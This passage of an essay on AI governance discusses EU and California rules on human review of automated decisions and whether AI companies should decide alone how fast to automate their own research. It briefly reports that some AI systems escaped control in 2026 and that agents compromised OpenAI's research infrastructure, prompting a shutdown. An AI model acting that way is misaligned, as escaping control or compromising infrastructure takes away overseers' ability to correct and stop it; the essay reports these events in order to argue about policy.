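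Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. A separate article requires whoever uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

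Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. Suppose a landlord's scheduling system scores how fast a caretaker works, and the landlord wants to dismiss him for a low score. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars the landlord from relying solely on the score, starting on 1 July 2027. If the landlord relies primarily on it, he must direct a person to corroborate it, and he may not use it if that person cannot do so or finds it misleading. He must also tell the caretaker in writing that he relied on the system and give him a person to contact.

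National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the employee's file finds that he was on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would have confirmed it. The statute lets reviewers corroborate an output with the data behind it, so TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) overstates the requirement when it reports that they must bring their own evidence. The statute does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says the courts will probably test what it means.

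*Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom vetoed a broader version of the law in 2025, complaining that it imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". That bill would also have covered hiring and promotion, and contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). SB 947 does not stop a system from rejecting a job applicant on its own.

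None of the three rules sets a minimum for how many bad decisions a reviewer must catch. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so a review that satisfies the law may still protect people very little. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps under competition, since firms have more reason to get around a limit the more it costs them, and countries without the limit may grow richer. California's civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation, so an employer who saved more than that by skipping a review could treat the penalty as a fee, unless they feared the other damages a court might award.

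The waivers differ in who may authorise a delegation. Under the GDPR, each person decides for herself, which protects her but not others harmed by her choice. California lets workers decide as an organised group, so a union can trade the right to a human review for protections it values more. Under the AI Act, the legislature decides for everyone.

### AI companies that delegate their own research

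The same problem is much larger when AI companies use AI systems to build better ones. Each company can authorise this for itself, but if the resulting systems escape control, as some briefly did in 2026, the harm will extend beyond its shareholders.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a human in the research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's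 AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

So far, OpenAI has mostly delegated the means of its research to agents and left the goals to people, who still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

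But the researchers also have to judge what the agents produce, and each working day now brings three agent-days of work to review. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in that position can slow down to the pace of its reviewers or review less thoroughly. If its rivals review less thoroughly, it faces the same choice as the ten firms.

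OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it admits it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. It says that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices", but OpenAI is deciding for itself until somebody makes those choices.

### Who should set the pace

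Companies can act fastest. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it trained them, without having to wait for a law. But when in August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A limit on one model may therefore slow research much less than it appears to.

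Even some people inside the companies do not want the companies alone to set the pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic wants a mechanism through which companies in several countries could slow down or pause and verify that the others had done the same. It argues that a pause by one company would only change who leads. In the ten-firm example, a firm that holds back alone is 2 worse off, which partly supports this argument. But each of the other nine is 1 better off, so a lone pause can do some good unless the rivals speed up to compensate.

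At the end of September, several large AI companies agreed at the White House to take responsibility for the safety of their own systems. TechRadar reports that the agreement is "morally binding". Such a promise lets the companies decide how fast to proceed, and each still gains by going ahead unless it would lose something by breaking the promise.

A government can bind every company on its territory, and voters can remove it. But its rules stop at the border, and it may not want to slow its own companies while another country's continue. An international body could in principle bind companies everywhere, but it would need the right to inspect data centres in countries that distrust one another. The power to halt research everywhere is also a great deal to give officials whom no electorate can dismiss.

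The case for public authorisation is that the people who would bear the losses have not consented, and a legislature is the closest thing they have to a common principal. The legislature can also impose a charge or limit on all ten firms at once, which no single firm can do.

Authorisation takes time, and delay also harms people. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that result holds elsewhere, a regulator who took a year to approve the system would leave about 140 cancers undetected for every 100,000 women screened in that year. Regulators also depend on the companies they regulate for information, and a licensing process that a large company can handle with a few lawyers may keep a small one out of the market. Governments also have their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect some to welcome AI because it can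 be used for surveillance and can do the work of officials without ever refusing an order, so government approval may not protect the public.

These objections are stronger against a system in which officials approve each delegation separately than against general conditions that a legislature sets in advance, which is how Locke thought legislatures should govern. A law could let companies automate their research as long as outsiders can measure how far the automation has gone and somebody can stop it. The permission could lapse unless the legislature renews it every two years.

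Legislators would still have to decide what happens if they fail to renew it in time. If the research may continue, companies gain by stalling the debate. If it must stop, a deadlocked parliament could block useful work for months. It seems better to let work continue on a screening system that hospitals can switch off the day a fault appears. Research that could produce a system nobody can recall should stop until the legislature has voted.
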